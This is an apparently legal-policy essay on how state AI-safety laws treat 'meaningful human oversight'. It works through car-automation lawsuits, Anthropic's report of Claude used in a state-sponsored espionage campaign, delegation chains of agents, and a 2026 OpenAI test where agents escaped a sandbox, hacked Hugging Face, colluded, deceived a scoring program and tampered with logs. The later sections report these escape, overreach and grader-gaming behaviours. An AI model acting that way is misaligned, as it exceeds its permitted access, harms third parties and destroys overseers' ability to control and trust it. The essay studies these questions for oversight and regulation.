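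Riad's case is the only one of the three from a state with the oversight clause, but his plea does little to clarify what counts as supervision. In *People v. Bennett* (1991), the California Supreme Court defined gross negligence as care so slight that it raises a presumption of conscious indifference to the consequences. A driver can therefore be grossly negligent while taking some care. A conviction for gross negligence would be evidence that supervision was poor, but would not establish that there was no meaningful supervision.

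### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida case is the most useful of the three, because a jury had to divide responsibility between the human and the company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control held the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he had pressed the accelerator to go faster. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and went through a T-junction at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

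Judge Beth Bloom set out the largely undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). McGee knew that he, not the car, was responsible for noticing a stop sign. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and he admitted nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

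Tesla's system nevertheless let him neglect that job repeatedly. The owner's manual warned drivers to use Autopilot's steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee turn it on where he was. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system shut off because he was inattentive. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. On the final drive, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, but McGee was looking at the floor.

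Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the rest go to trial. As Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains, she held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed to handle. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent responsible. McGee had already settled and was not part of the trial, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*.

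The jury awarded $329 million in total. It held Tesla liable for $42.6 million of the compensatory damages and all $200 million of the punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, was still pending in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on 9 July, business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving. They object to holding Tesla liable for leaving out camera-based driver monitoring and other features that were not standard at the time. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw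 out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The evidence that McGee wasn't looking would stand even if a reversal changed who pays.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's lawyer made an argument that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had developed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a complex system takes the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organization behind it.

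One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argued that automation had also left them with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a confusing and dangerous moment.

The Tempe crash fits her description in part. Uber had disabled one safeguard and removed another, and relied on Vasquez to make up for both. The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. Yet Vasquez was the only person convicted. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticizes the NTSB for naming Vasquez's conduct as the probable cause while listing the company's failures only as contributing factors.

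But an assigned supervisor has duties that other people's lives may depend on. Uber had trained Vasquez to look out for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and forbade phone use at the wheel. Unlike the pilots, who were giving a confusing emergency their full attention, she missed a visible hazard because she was looking elsewhere. She would probably have had time to stop if she had been looking at the road.

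That is a good answer to the claim that she bore no responsibility, but it does not excuse Uber. A company that gives one person a tedious job, knows that people do it badly, and rarely checks on that person has contributed to the result. The Florida jury took roughly this view when it held both Tesla and McGee responsible.

In the road cases, the company is blamed less because there was a person in the seat. Under the oversight clause, a nominal supervisor, such as the temporary worker who approves every intrusion, could mean that a developer doesn't have to report an attack.

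### Supervision as a role and as a practice

Vasquez had the role of a supervisor, with a job description, training, a clear view and a brake pedal, but did not supervise in the last seconds, which would have meant watching what the machine did, judging it and stepping in when necessary. The Florida order mentions a Tesla commercial with the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The line fairly describes someone who has the role but does not supervise, though there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial.

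The clause is better read as requiring someone to actually supervise the model, since it concerns what happens while the model acts. Assigning a person to supervise is only evidence that someone was watching.

But actual oversight is a matter of degree, and whether a court finds any can depend on the period it examines. Vasquez faced the road for much of the drive. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. There was some oversight and at least one real intervention during the trip as a whole, but almost none of either in the last six seconds.

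A court should look at the period in which a supervisor could have prevented the harm. In a car at 45 mph, that period lasts a few seconds. For an AI agent that breaks into 300 companies over a weekend, it may last two days. An engineer who looks away from such an agent for six seconds, or even takes a lunch break, has not stopped supervising it. But if she leaves on Friday evening and the break-ins start on Saturday, her careful work on Friday afternoon does not count as supervising them, unless she had approved something very close to what the agent did.

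McGee also changed what the car did by pressing the accelerator, and a developer might call a similar act "intervention". Suppose an operator removes the speed limit on an agent's network scans because the work is going slowly, then turns to something else. The agent strays into a hospital's systems and wipes them. The operator made the agent faster and may have made the damage worse, but did not influence where the agent went. It would be odd to treat removing the limit as meaningful intervention in the attack.

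McGee's 23 strikeouts are relevant to the developer's duties before any incident. A company that records this pattern knows that a user is supposed to be supervising and isn't. If a frontier developer had similar records of customers ignoring an agent's warnings, it could hardly treat unsupervised use as unforeseeable when it assessed catastrophic risks.

### Fault and the oversight clause

These cases decide who was at fault, while a court applying the clause would decide only whether meaningful oversight existed. The Florida jury could assign 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. A court applying the clause must answer yes or no, and neither act allows a finding of partial oversight.

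A person who supervises an AI agent negligently may still be supervising it. An engineer might follow an agent's log closely but misread a command that any competent colleague would have stopped. She has been careless, and if the command destroys a hospital's records, the hospital may have a good claim against her employer. But the clause probably would not apply, because she was overseeing the agent.

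Conversely, a company might assign one employee to watch 500 agents, each taking several actions a minute, on a single screen. If one of them carries out an attack she never noticed, a jury might reasonably blame only the company, but the attack would still have happened without meaningful human oversight.

The Florida order records the view that the operator of a car like McGee's "is in control of the vehicle and responsible for what occurs". In context, that describes a driver's legal responsibility, which McGee kept while he was reaching for his phone, and does not mean that he was in practical control of the car at that moment. Traffic law gives every driver this responsibility, but no comparable general law assigns it to a person who starts an AI agent. A developer would therefore have even less basis for inferring actual oversight from that person's role.

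The two kinds of case also give a company opposite reasons for saying whether a person was watching. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and his inattention helps that argument. If a developer's agent had attacked a hospital, the developer might want to tell a jury that the customer's operator had ignored the agent for hours. It would then struggle to persuade the Attorney General that the same operator had been supervising the agent and that it therefore had no catastrophic incident to report.

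## The 2025 AI-run espionage campaign and delegated agent chains

The drivers in the road cases were supposed to prevent harm but weren't watching. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people followed their AI system's work more closely, but they were using it to break into companies and government agencies. A court applying the oversight clause would have to decide whether attackers' supervision of their own attack counts as meaningful. The campaign also used a chain of AI agents, which makes it harder to say what the people at the top of the chain were supervising.

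### What people did in the GTG-1002 campaign

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Its software used Claude to divide each attack into small tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out.

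Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In a blog post under the same title, Anthropic puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to active intrusion, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, access to especially sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take and keep.

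Two examples in the full report suggest how long the operators' reviews took. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator took two to ten minutes to read its findings and approve an intrusion. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Even two minutes is 100 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim. But in the database example, Claude had already downloaded the data when the operator approved the final selection, so that review came too late to prevent the copying.

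The operators had reason to read Claude's output carefully, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. They also seem to have been at work while the agents were running. According to CyberScoop, usage logs indicate that the group mostly operated from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, a schedule that an unattended system would not have needed.

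Outside researchers doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, and that Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for not publishing the digital traces that would help others recognize the attacks. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can".

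Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. If an operator chose targets in a meeting or checked Claude's results with another tool, that work would not appear in Anthropic's logs. The human share may therefore have been larger than the estimate. If the doubters are right, humans supervised the attack more closely than Anthropic believed, and the oversight clause is less likely to cover it.

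### Whether an attacker's oversight counts

Neither state law was in force in September 2025, and nothing suggests that the campaign came near the harm thresholds, since Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and gave no damage figure. But suppose that next year a similar group uses the same kind of software to destroy hospital records worth $2 billion, with people making the same five or so decisions.

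Read literally, the clause does not cover this attack. The word "human" is not limited to law-abiding people. The operators chose the victims, read reports before approving the intrusions and could have refused. That is at least supervision, however much of the execution they left to the AI.

The drafting history supports the literal reading. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had no oversight condition for cyberattacks. If a criminal's supervision never counted as oversight, adding the condition would have excluded very few attacks, because nearly every cyberattack has a criminal behind it and a law-abiding supervisor would normally stop it. The weapons item also shows that the drafters knew how to cover a model that helps people do harm, since it applies to "expert-level assistance" no matter who directs the work.

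The reply is that oversight implies a check on harm. One dictionary sense of "oversight" is "watchful and responsible care", which excludes a burglar's lookout, who is watchful but not responsible. The two acts also refer to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", meaning safeguards, which an attacker does not provide. The purpose of incident reporting supports the same reading. A state that wants to know when models can carry out most of a major attack would want to know about this one, and the attackers' careful management did not make it less dangerous.

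This argument works much better for "oversight" than for "intervention" or "supervision". A gang leader can supervise a robbery, and he can intervene in it by sending his men to a different bank. Because any one of the three is probably enough to avoid the clause, the state would have to show that all of them imply protection. It could rely on the rule that courts read listed words together, but the three words most clearly share the idea of authority over the one doing the work, whatever its purpose.

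A state could then argue that the attackers had no real authority over Claude, since they obtained its help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. This argument is also weak. The evasion clause refers to a model evading the control of its "user", which implies that users have control, and it does not require them to have gained that control honestly.

The literal reading is therefore stronger, although it would let a foreign intelligence service keep its attack outside the definition of catastrophic risk by supervising it well. A judge might dislike that result, and SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally would give her some room to avoid it. But the result isn't absurd, because the legislature may have meant to leave human-directed attacks to criminal law and concentrate on attacks that no person was directing.

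Anthropic's own report would not settle the matter. The state's lawyers would quote its statement that the AI acted with "minimal human oversight", and the developer's lawyers would quote its statement that people served in "strategic supervisory roles". "Minimal" is closer in meaning to "limited", which the legislature removed from the bill, than to "no meaningful".

If only protective oversight counted, the relevant humans would be Anthropic's staff, who investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as they identified them. A ban is an intervention by someone with authority over the model. But the bans could affect only what the attackers had not yet done, so they were not oversight of intrusions that had already succeeded. The fact that a developer eventually stopped an attack therefore does not show that the attack was supervised.

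### What each reading does to a risk assessment

On the literal reading, a developer assessing catastrophic risk under the clause would need to assess only cyberattacks that a person starts and then leaves alone. If only protective oversight counts, the developer would also have to assess attacks that criminals direct at every stage, which would bring back most of the July draft.

The choice of reading matters less than it seems, because the assessment concerns what could foreseeably happen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that an agent that needs a person's approval may seem safer than one that works alone, but the risks are similar if a simple approval is enough for it to succeed. An attacker who has software with five approval points can try removing them. The software might then fail more often, since Anthropic regarded Claude's invented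 results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But Murray argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that it would be foolish to assume AI-enabled hacking will stay as poor as its critics think it is. A developer that knows about GTG-1002 should therefore assess the unsupervised version under either reading.

The choice of reading matters much more after an incident. Under the literal reading, the developer would not have to report the $2 billion attack as a materialized catastrophic risk unless another item in the definition applied. If only protective oversight counts, the developer would have to report it.

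Either way, a developer would have to judge how closely strangers had supervised an attack, and it might have only their requests to its model as evidence. Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 operation, which would meet California's reporting deadline but could miss New York's 72-hour one. But New York lets developers amend a report, so a developer unsure of the attackers' role could report what it knows and correct the report later.

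### Five roles for a person

Lawful users also face the question of how much supervision is enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". If the legislature had kept the word "limited", almost any serious crime by an agent would have met the oversight condition by definition. Under "no meaningful", a court instead has to look at what the person did.

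Feng and colleagues distinguish five user roles, from most to least involved. They treat the user's role as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. The last column of this table, which applies the oversight clause to these roles, is not part of their framework.

| Role | What the person does | What the agent does | Meaningful oversight? |
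|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | plans and directs the work | helps when asked, or suggests steps for approval | Yes |
| Collaborator | shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | works on its own share | Yes, if she follows the agent's share |
| Consultant | gives feedback and direction, and can pause the agent | plans and leads the work | Usually |
| Approver | resolves problems the agent can't, and signs off consequential actions | makes all other decisions | Depends on what she approves and what she knows |
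| Observer | reads activity logs and can switch everything off | makes all the decisions | Only if she is watching and could stop it in time |

The GTG-1002 operators were somewhere between consultants and approvers. They set the direction and read reports at each stage, but for hours at a time they left the agents to decide how to proceed.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts all five of these roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can support regulation. New York's DIGIT could likewise use the roles to describe which arrangements need closer examination.

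A product's label can't show what its user did, though. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and against assuming that a system isn't acting as an agent because a person sometimes intervenes.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test that would help with the forward-looking duties. An evaluator first runs an agent on a task without human help. If the agent fails, the evaluator adds basic approvals, then feedback, then further involvement until the agent succeeds. If a model completed a simulated attack without help, its developer would struggle to argue that an unsupervised attack was unforeseeable. If the model needed approval at each stage, the developer would know how much human involvement such an attack takes, but not whether the people giving those approvals would be paying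 attention.

### Five approvals in 1,000 actions

Suppose one person instructs a lead agent, which directs 20 other agents. Each of the 20 takes 50 actions, for a total of 1,000. The person approves five of these, or 0.5 percent, and the agents break into a payroll company and delete its backups.

In one version of this attack, the person decides which company to attack, whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords, whether to delete the backups and what ransom to demand. Before each decision she reads a short, accurate explanation, and the agents wait for her answer. The other 995 actions mostly carry out her decisions. On the literal reading of the clause, she has meaningfully supervised the attack.

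In another version, she approves the installation of a program, a payment for extra computing time, the restart of a stalled agent and two logins. The lead agent picks the payroll company and has the backups deleted without asking her. She again approves 0.5 percent of the actions, but none of those approvals concerns the break-in or the deletion. Unless she follows the work in some other way, nobody meaningfully supervises the attack.

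A high share of approvals can be just as misleading. If she carefully reviews all 950 actions of 19 agents while the twentieth deletes the backups, she has approved 95 percent of the actions but had no part in the one that did the damage.

Her approval of the deletion would also mean little if she didn't know what she was approving. The agent that found the backups might describe them correctly to the lead agent, which might then ask her for permission to "clear old storage". Each additional agent between her and the work can leave out information. Claude exaggerated its results when it reported to the GTG-1002 operators, and a person who sees only a summary of other agents' summaries is even less likely to notice such errors. She could judge the request much better if she could open the logs of the agent that would do the deleting.

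It also matters who picked the five requests. The GTG-1002 reviews came at the same kinds of stages, which suggests that the attackers had built them into their software. If the lead agent instead decides what to ask her, it controls what she oversees. Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can always tell which actions are consequential. They add that an agent with its own aims could exploit a user who has stopped paying attention and gradually persuade her to approve riskier actions.

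A chain of agents can also act faster than the person at the top can respond. If the 20 agents together took two actions a second, a rate the GTG-1002 agents sometimes reached, they would finish all 1,000 actions in just over eight minutes. If the others keep working while she spends two minutes on one request, they will take another 240 actions. A request therefore gives her more influence if it pauses every agent whose work depends on the answer.

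### When the approver is another AI

In many chains, an AI system approves some or all of the requests. Feng and colleagues allow for this by defining a "user" as a human or an AI that makes the initial request, so a lead agent is the user of the agents it directs. Under the statutes, though, an AI's approval is not human oversight.

This could produce odd results, because an AI approver that reads every request may catch more than a tired person who reads none. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", did substantially better in Anthropic's offices. The AI CEO may have helped, but it did not make the business reliable. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation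 5.

An AI approver may also share the weaknesses of the agents it checks. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems, and two copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistake. The GTG-1002 attackers gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A human or AI approver that saw the tasks one at a time might well have approved them all.

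A developer could answer that a person oversaw the agents by setting the rules for the AI approver. The strength of that answer depends on which choices the person made in setting them. If she tells the approver to allow access only to 40 listed servers, she has settled where the agents may go. If she lists hospital servers because she wants them destroyed, she has also made the choice that causes the harm, and the approver just applies it. But if she tells the approver to allow "whatever seems reasonable", the approver makes that choice without any person having considered the hospital.

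The rules are weaker evidence of oversight when the approver misapplies them. Suppose the approver mistakenly lets an agent attack a server that is not on the list. The person had forbidden that attack, but forbidding an attack in advance is different from watching for it. If the approver had alerted her and she had investigated, she would have been overseeing the agents at that moment.

Corporate law is a useful comparison because directors also oversee many activities they don't observe directly. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a shareholder's suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. Managers had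 received reports of contamination, but the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety.

These decisions suggest that setting rules can be part of oversight but isn't enough if the person never learns how the rules are working. The standard for directors is deliberately easy to meet, and the clause's "no meaningful" standard seems to be too, so a person who fails the directors' standard would have trouble claiming meaningful oversight. The comparison is less helpful on timing, because a board can correct a slow failure at its next quarterly meeting, while a group of agents may finish an attack before anyone reads the first alert.

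### What agency law says about chains

Agency law has long dealt with people who act through agents who, in turn, act through others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the subject, uses the term "subagent" for someone an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. For example, a homeowner might hire a broker to sell her house, and the broker might hire a second broker to find buyers. The first broker needs authority to hire the second and is responsible to the homeowner for what the second one does.

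Unless the principal forbids delegation, California's Civil Code lets an agent delegate a purely mechanical act, an act that only the subagent can lawfully perform, or work that people in that place usually delegate. The principal must specially authorize any other delegation. The code thus treats a task that requires no judgment differently from one that the principal entrusted to a particular person's discretion.

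That distinction fits the 1,000 actions fairly well. A person who has decided to delete a company's backups is still connected to the deletion even if an agent 20 places down the list types the command. If she told the lead agent only to "make some money from the payroll sector", she left all the judgment to that agent, which may have passed some of it on. Her position is better if she knew the lead agent would direct other agents and limited what it could delegate to them.

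But agency law can't show that she was overseeing them. An employer is generally liable for a delivery driver's careless driving on the job, even if the employer had trained the driver well and was on holiday at the time. The *Restatement* separately makes principals liable for their own negligence in supervising an agent, which would be unnecessary if having an agent always meant supervising them. A developer therefore cannot prove oversight by showing that an AI agent was acting on someone's behalf.

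There is also the formal obstacle that the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because an agent must be a person. On that view, the lead agent and the 20 below it are a single complicated tool that she is using. That makes it easier to hold her responsible for the result, but it doesn't establish that she oversaw the work, because someone can use a tool without watching it.

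The rules for supervising law firm staff come closer to the statutory question. New York's Rule 5.3 requires firms to supervise nonlawyers' work adequately. The amount of supervision required depends on factors such as the worker's experience, the amount of work and the likelihood of ethical problems. A partner with 20 paralegals need not read all 1,000 documents they prepare, but she should closely review the one that could waive a client's rights. This adequacy standard demands more than the clause does, but it shows that lawyers already judge supervision by where the supervisor directs her attention.

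### Chains that cross company lines

The agents in a chain may come from different developers. Suppose the lead agent runs on one company's model, and the 20 agents that delete the backups run on another's. Those 20 have taken instructions only from an AI system, so their developer might conclude that its model acted with no human oversight, even though the person at the top of the chain approved the deletion.

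The better approach is to ask whether the conduct carried out her decision. If she chose to have the backups deleted and the lead agent passed that choice on accurately, she supervised the deletion, whichever company's model carried it out. If the lead agent came up with the deletion itself, neither developer can rely on her as the human supervisor. A related problem is that 21 copies of one model in a chain could count as a single frontier model or as 21 separate actors. Legal scholars have only begun to work on this. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a forthcoming article by Yonathan Arbel and others on how to count AI systems for liability purposes.

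The evasion clause also leaves a gap here, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" as an individual or an organization but does not define a "user". If one of the 20 agents ignores an order from the lead agent, it has evaded the control of its "user" as Feng and colleagues use the term. A court would more likely give "user" its ordinary meaning of a person and ask whether the agent had escaped the control of the human at the top.

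Gardhouse and colleagues examine the EU's AI Act, but two of their criticisms also apply to the state laws. They argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between companies along the chain, from the one that trains the model to the one that deploys the agent. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which so many organizations contribute that disclosure duties on any one of them do not cover the whole chain. The developer of the 20 agents may see 1,000 commands in its logs without knowing whether a person approved any of them.

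A developer might argue that several parties' contributions add up to meaningful oversight. Its own staff looked for misuse once a day, the company that built the agents wrote the approval rules, and the customer approved five requests. Pooling separate contributions is not new to the law. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own. But supervision requires someone to judge what is happening and act on it, and nobody is doing that for the backups if each of the three assumes that another is watching them.

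Better records would make these cases easier to decide. Zhu and Cai found that the open protocols agents use to exchange tasks help systems from different makers work together but don't establish that the delegation is trustworthy. They call for research on accountability between agents. Each instruction could carry a record of which person authorized it, what that person saw and what limits she set. A developer whose model received the order to delete the backups could then check whether any human had decided on it, and report the incident without guessing.

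## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and review after the fact

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI found out only a week after the intrusion ended. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and approved each stage of the attack. A court applying the oversight clause to the Hugging Face intrusion would have to decide how to treat people who could have stopped the agents but didn't know what the agents were doing, and whether learning of an attack afterwards can count as overseeing it.

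### Who knew what, and when

The most detailed account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that keep its released models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's answers, and broke in to look for them. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

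| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | reached the internet during training and left each other notes on an unauthorized message board | an OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26 June to 4 July | took administrator control of an internal software service | after an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
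| 5 to 6 July | | after a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 to 13 July | reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
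| 19 July | took further control of OpenAI's internal systems | a third alert reached OpenAI's staff |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, informed it and stopped the tests |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI agent system drove "end to end", but did not name OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

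OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. But the investigators looked only at events from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew at each point therefore comes almost entirely from the company's own account.

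### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI had monitoring tools, and people investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. All three concerned its internal systems, and no alert showed that its agents were inside another company's network. OpenAI concludes in its report that guardrails it uses for released products would have recognized the activity as unsafe, but they were not running in these tests. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

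OpenAI could have ended the tests at any point. It stopped them within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and nothing suggests it couldn't have done so on 27 June or 11 July. Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out of the company's systems but had no way to stop the test that was producing the agents.

OpenAI's staff lacked information, some more than others. Those who investigated on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board. When the company cleaned up on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. A court might attribute the staff's knowledge to the company, as the federal appeals court allowed in the Bank of New England case, but supervising the agents would have required somebody to act on it.

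### The clause applied to the intrusion

Breaking into another company's systems and copying its private code is a cyberattack in the ordinary meaning of the word. OpenAI's report calls the agents' conduct "computer network exploitation", a term the military has used for spying on a network as opposed to disrupting it. The distinction between exploiting a network and attacking it, which a developer could raise, is too technical for a public-safety statute, and the same report also uses the phrase "the Hugging Face attack". It doesn't matter that the agents were only trying to pass a test, because the clause sets no condition on motive.

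Between 11 and 13 July, there seems to have been no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. OpenAI's staff had set up the test and its limits, but nobody at the company knew the agents were acting outside those limits. Hugging Face's defenders stepped in, but like the hospital technician who pulls a server off the network, they had no authority over the model, so their defence should not count as oversight of it.

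OpenAI's best argument would be to treat everything from 26 June to 20 July as a single piece of conduct. On 5 July, people with authority over the agents shut down a service the agents had taken over and revoked the agents' access. That was a real intervention, and on the better reading of the clause one meaningful intervention is enough. But the staff intervened only in the takeover of an internal service. Thinking they had fixed the problem, they restarted the tests, and the agents then found a new way out and attacked a company that had played no part in the earlier events. That attack was a separate act, in which the staff had not intervened.

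Other states' attorneys general have described the same facts differently. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", while the Iowa Attorney General's Office said in a statement that the model acted "without reasonable controls or oversight". Alabama's description, if accurate, would satisfy the clause. Iowa's might not, because oversight can be unreasonably weak and still be meaningful. Because staff investigated the three alerts, it is hard to argue that OpenAI had no oversight of its tests all summer, but the alerts do little to show that anyone oversaw the three days at Hugging Face.

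The evasion clause fits more easily. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and it acknowledges that the agents circumvented controls meant to isolate them. According to NPR, California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted it "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 successful attacks. OpenAI could reply that it never lost the ability to end the tests, but an agent that leaves its sandbox unnoticed has evaded control until someone notices. A court could therefore find that the intrusion falls within the definition's list of conduct without ruling on human oversight.

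The harm was far too small for either clause to matter after the event. Nobody died or was injured, and no one has published a damage figure near $1 billion. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. So no catastrophic risk materialized on the natural reading of the statute, even though a model had behaved as the definition describes.

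### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

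Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three kinds of incident that require death, injury or catastrophic damage. But a model's deception of its developer is reportable even without harm if it subverts controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought it unclear whether the agents met each part of that legal test. They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, Greenblatt (2026) reported that agents had worked together for days to trick the program that scored their work, and had tried to tamper with logs. That makes deception much easier to establish. OpenAI could still argue that a scoring program measures ability and is not part of its "controls or monitoring".

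OpenAI would have less success with SB 53's exception for evaluations, which applies only to deception, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deceptive behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym measures hacking, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

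They considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest part to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's abilities increase that risk somewhat. The oversight clause gives the state a better argument here than elsewhere. If a large enough unsupervised cyberattack is a catastrophic risk, then agents that plan and carry out a smaller one for days, unnoticed, are evidence that the risk has grown. OpenAI's own report describes their abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". However, the statute requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, so skill at hacking isn't enough. The state would have to show that deceiving the scorer or altering logs made a catastrophe more likely, for example by making future attacks harder to detect.

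OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report with California. Such reports are confidential, so it may have filed one voluntarily, but Snow's testimony implies that the state did not think the company had to. He testified 16 days before the METR and Redwood findings came out, and his office has not publicly revisited whether a report was required.

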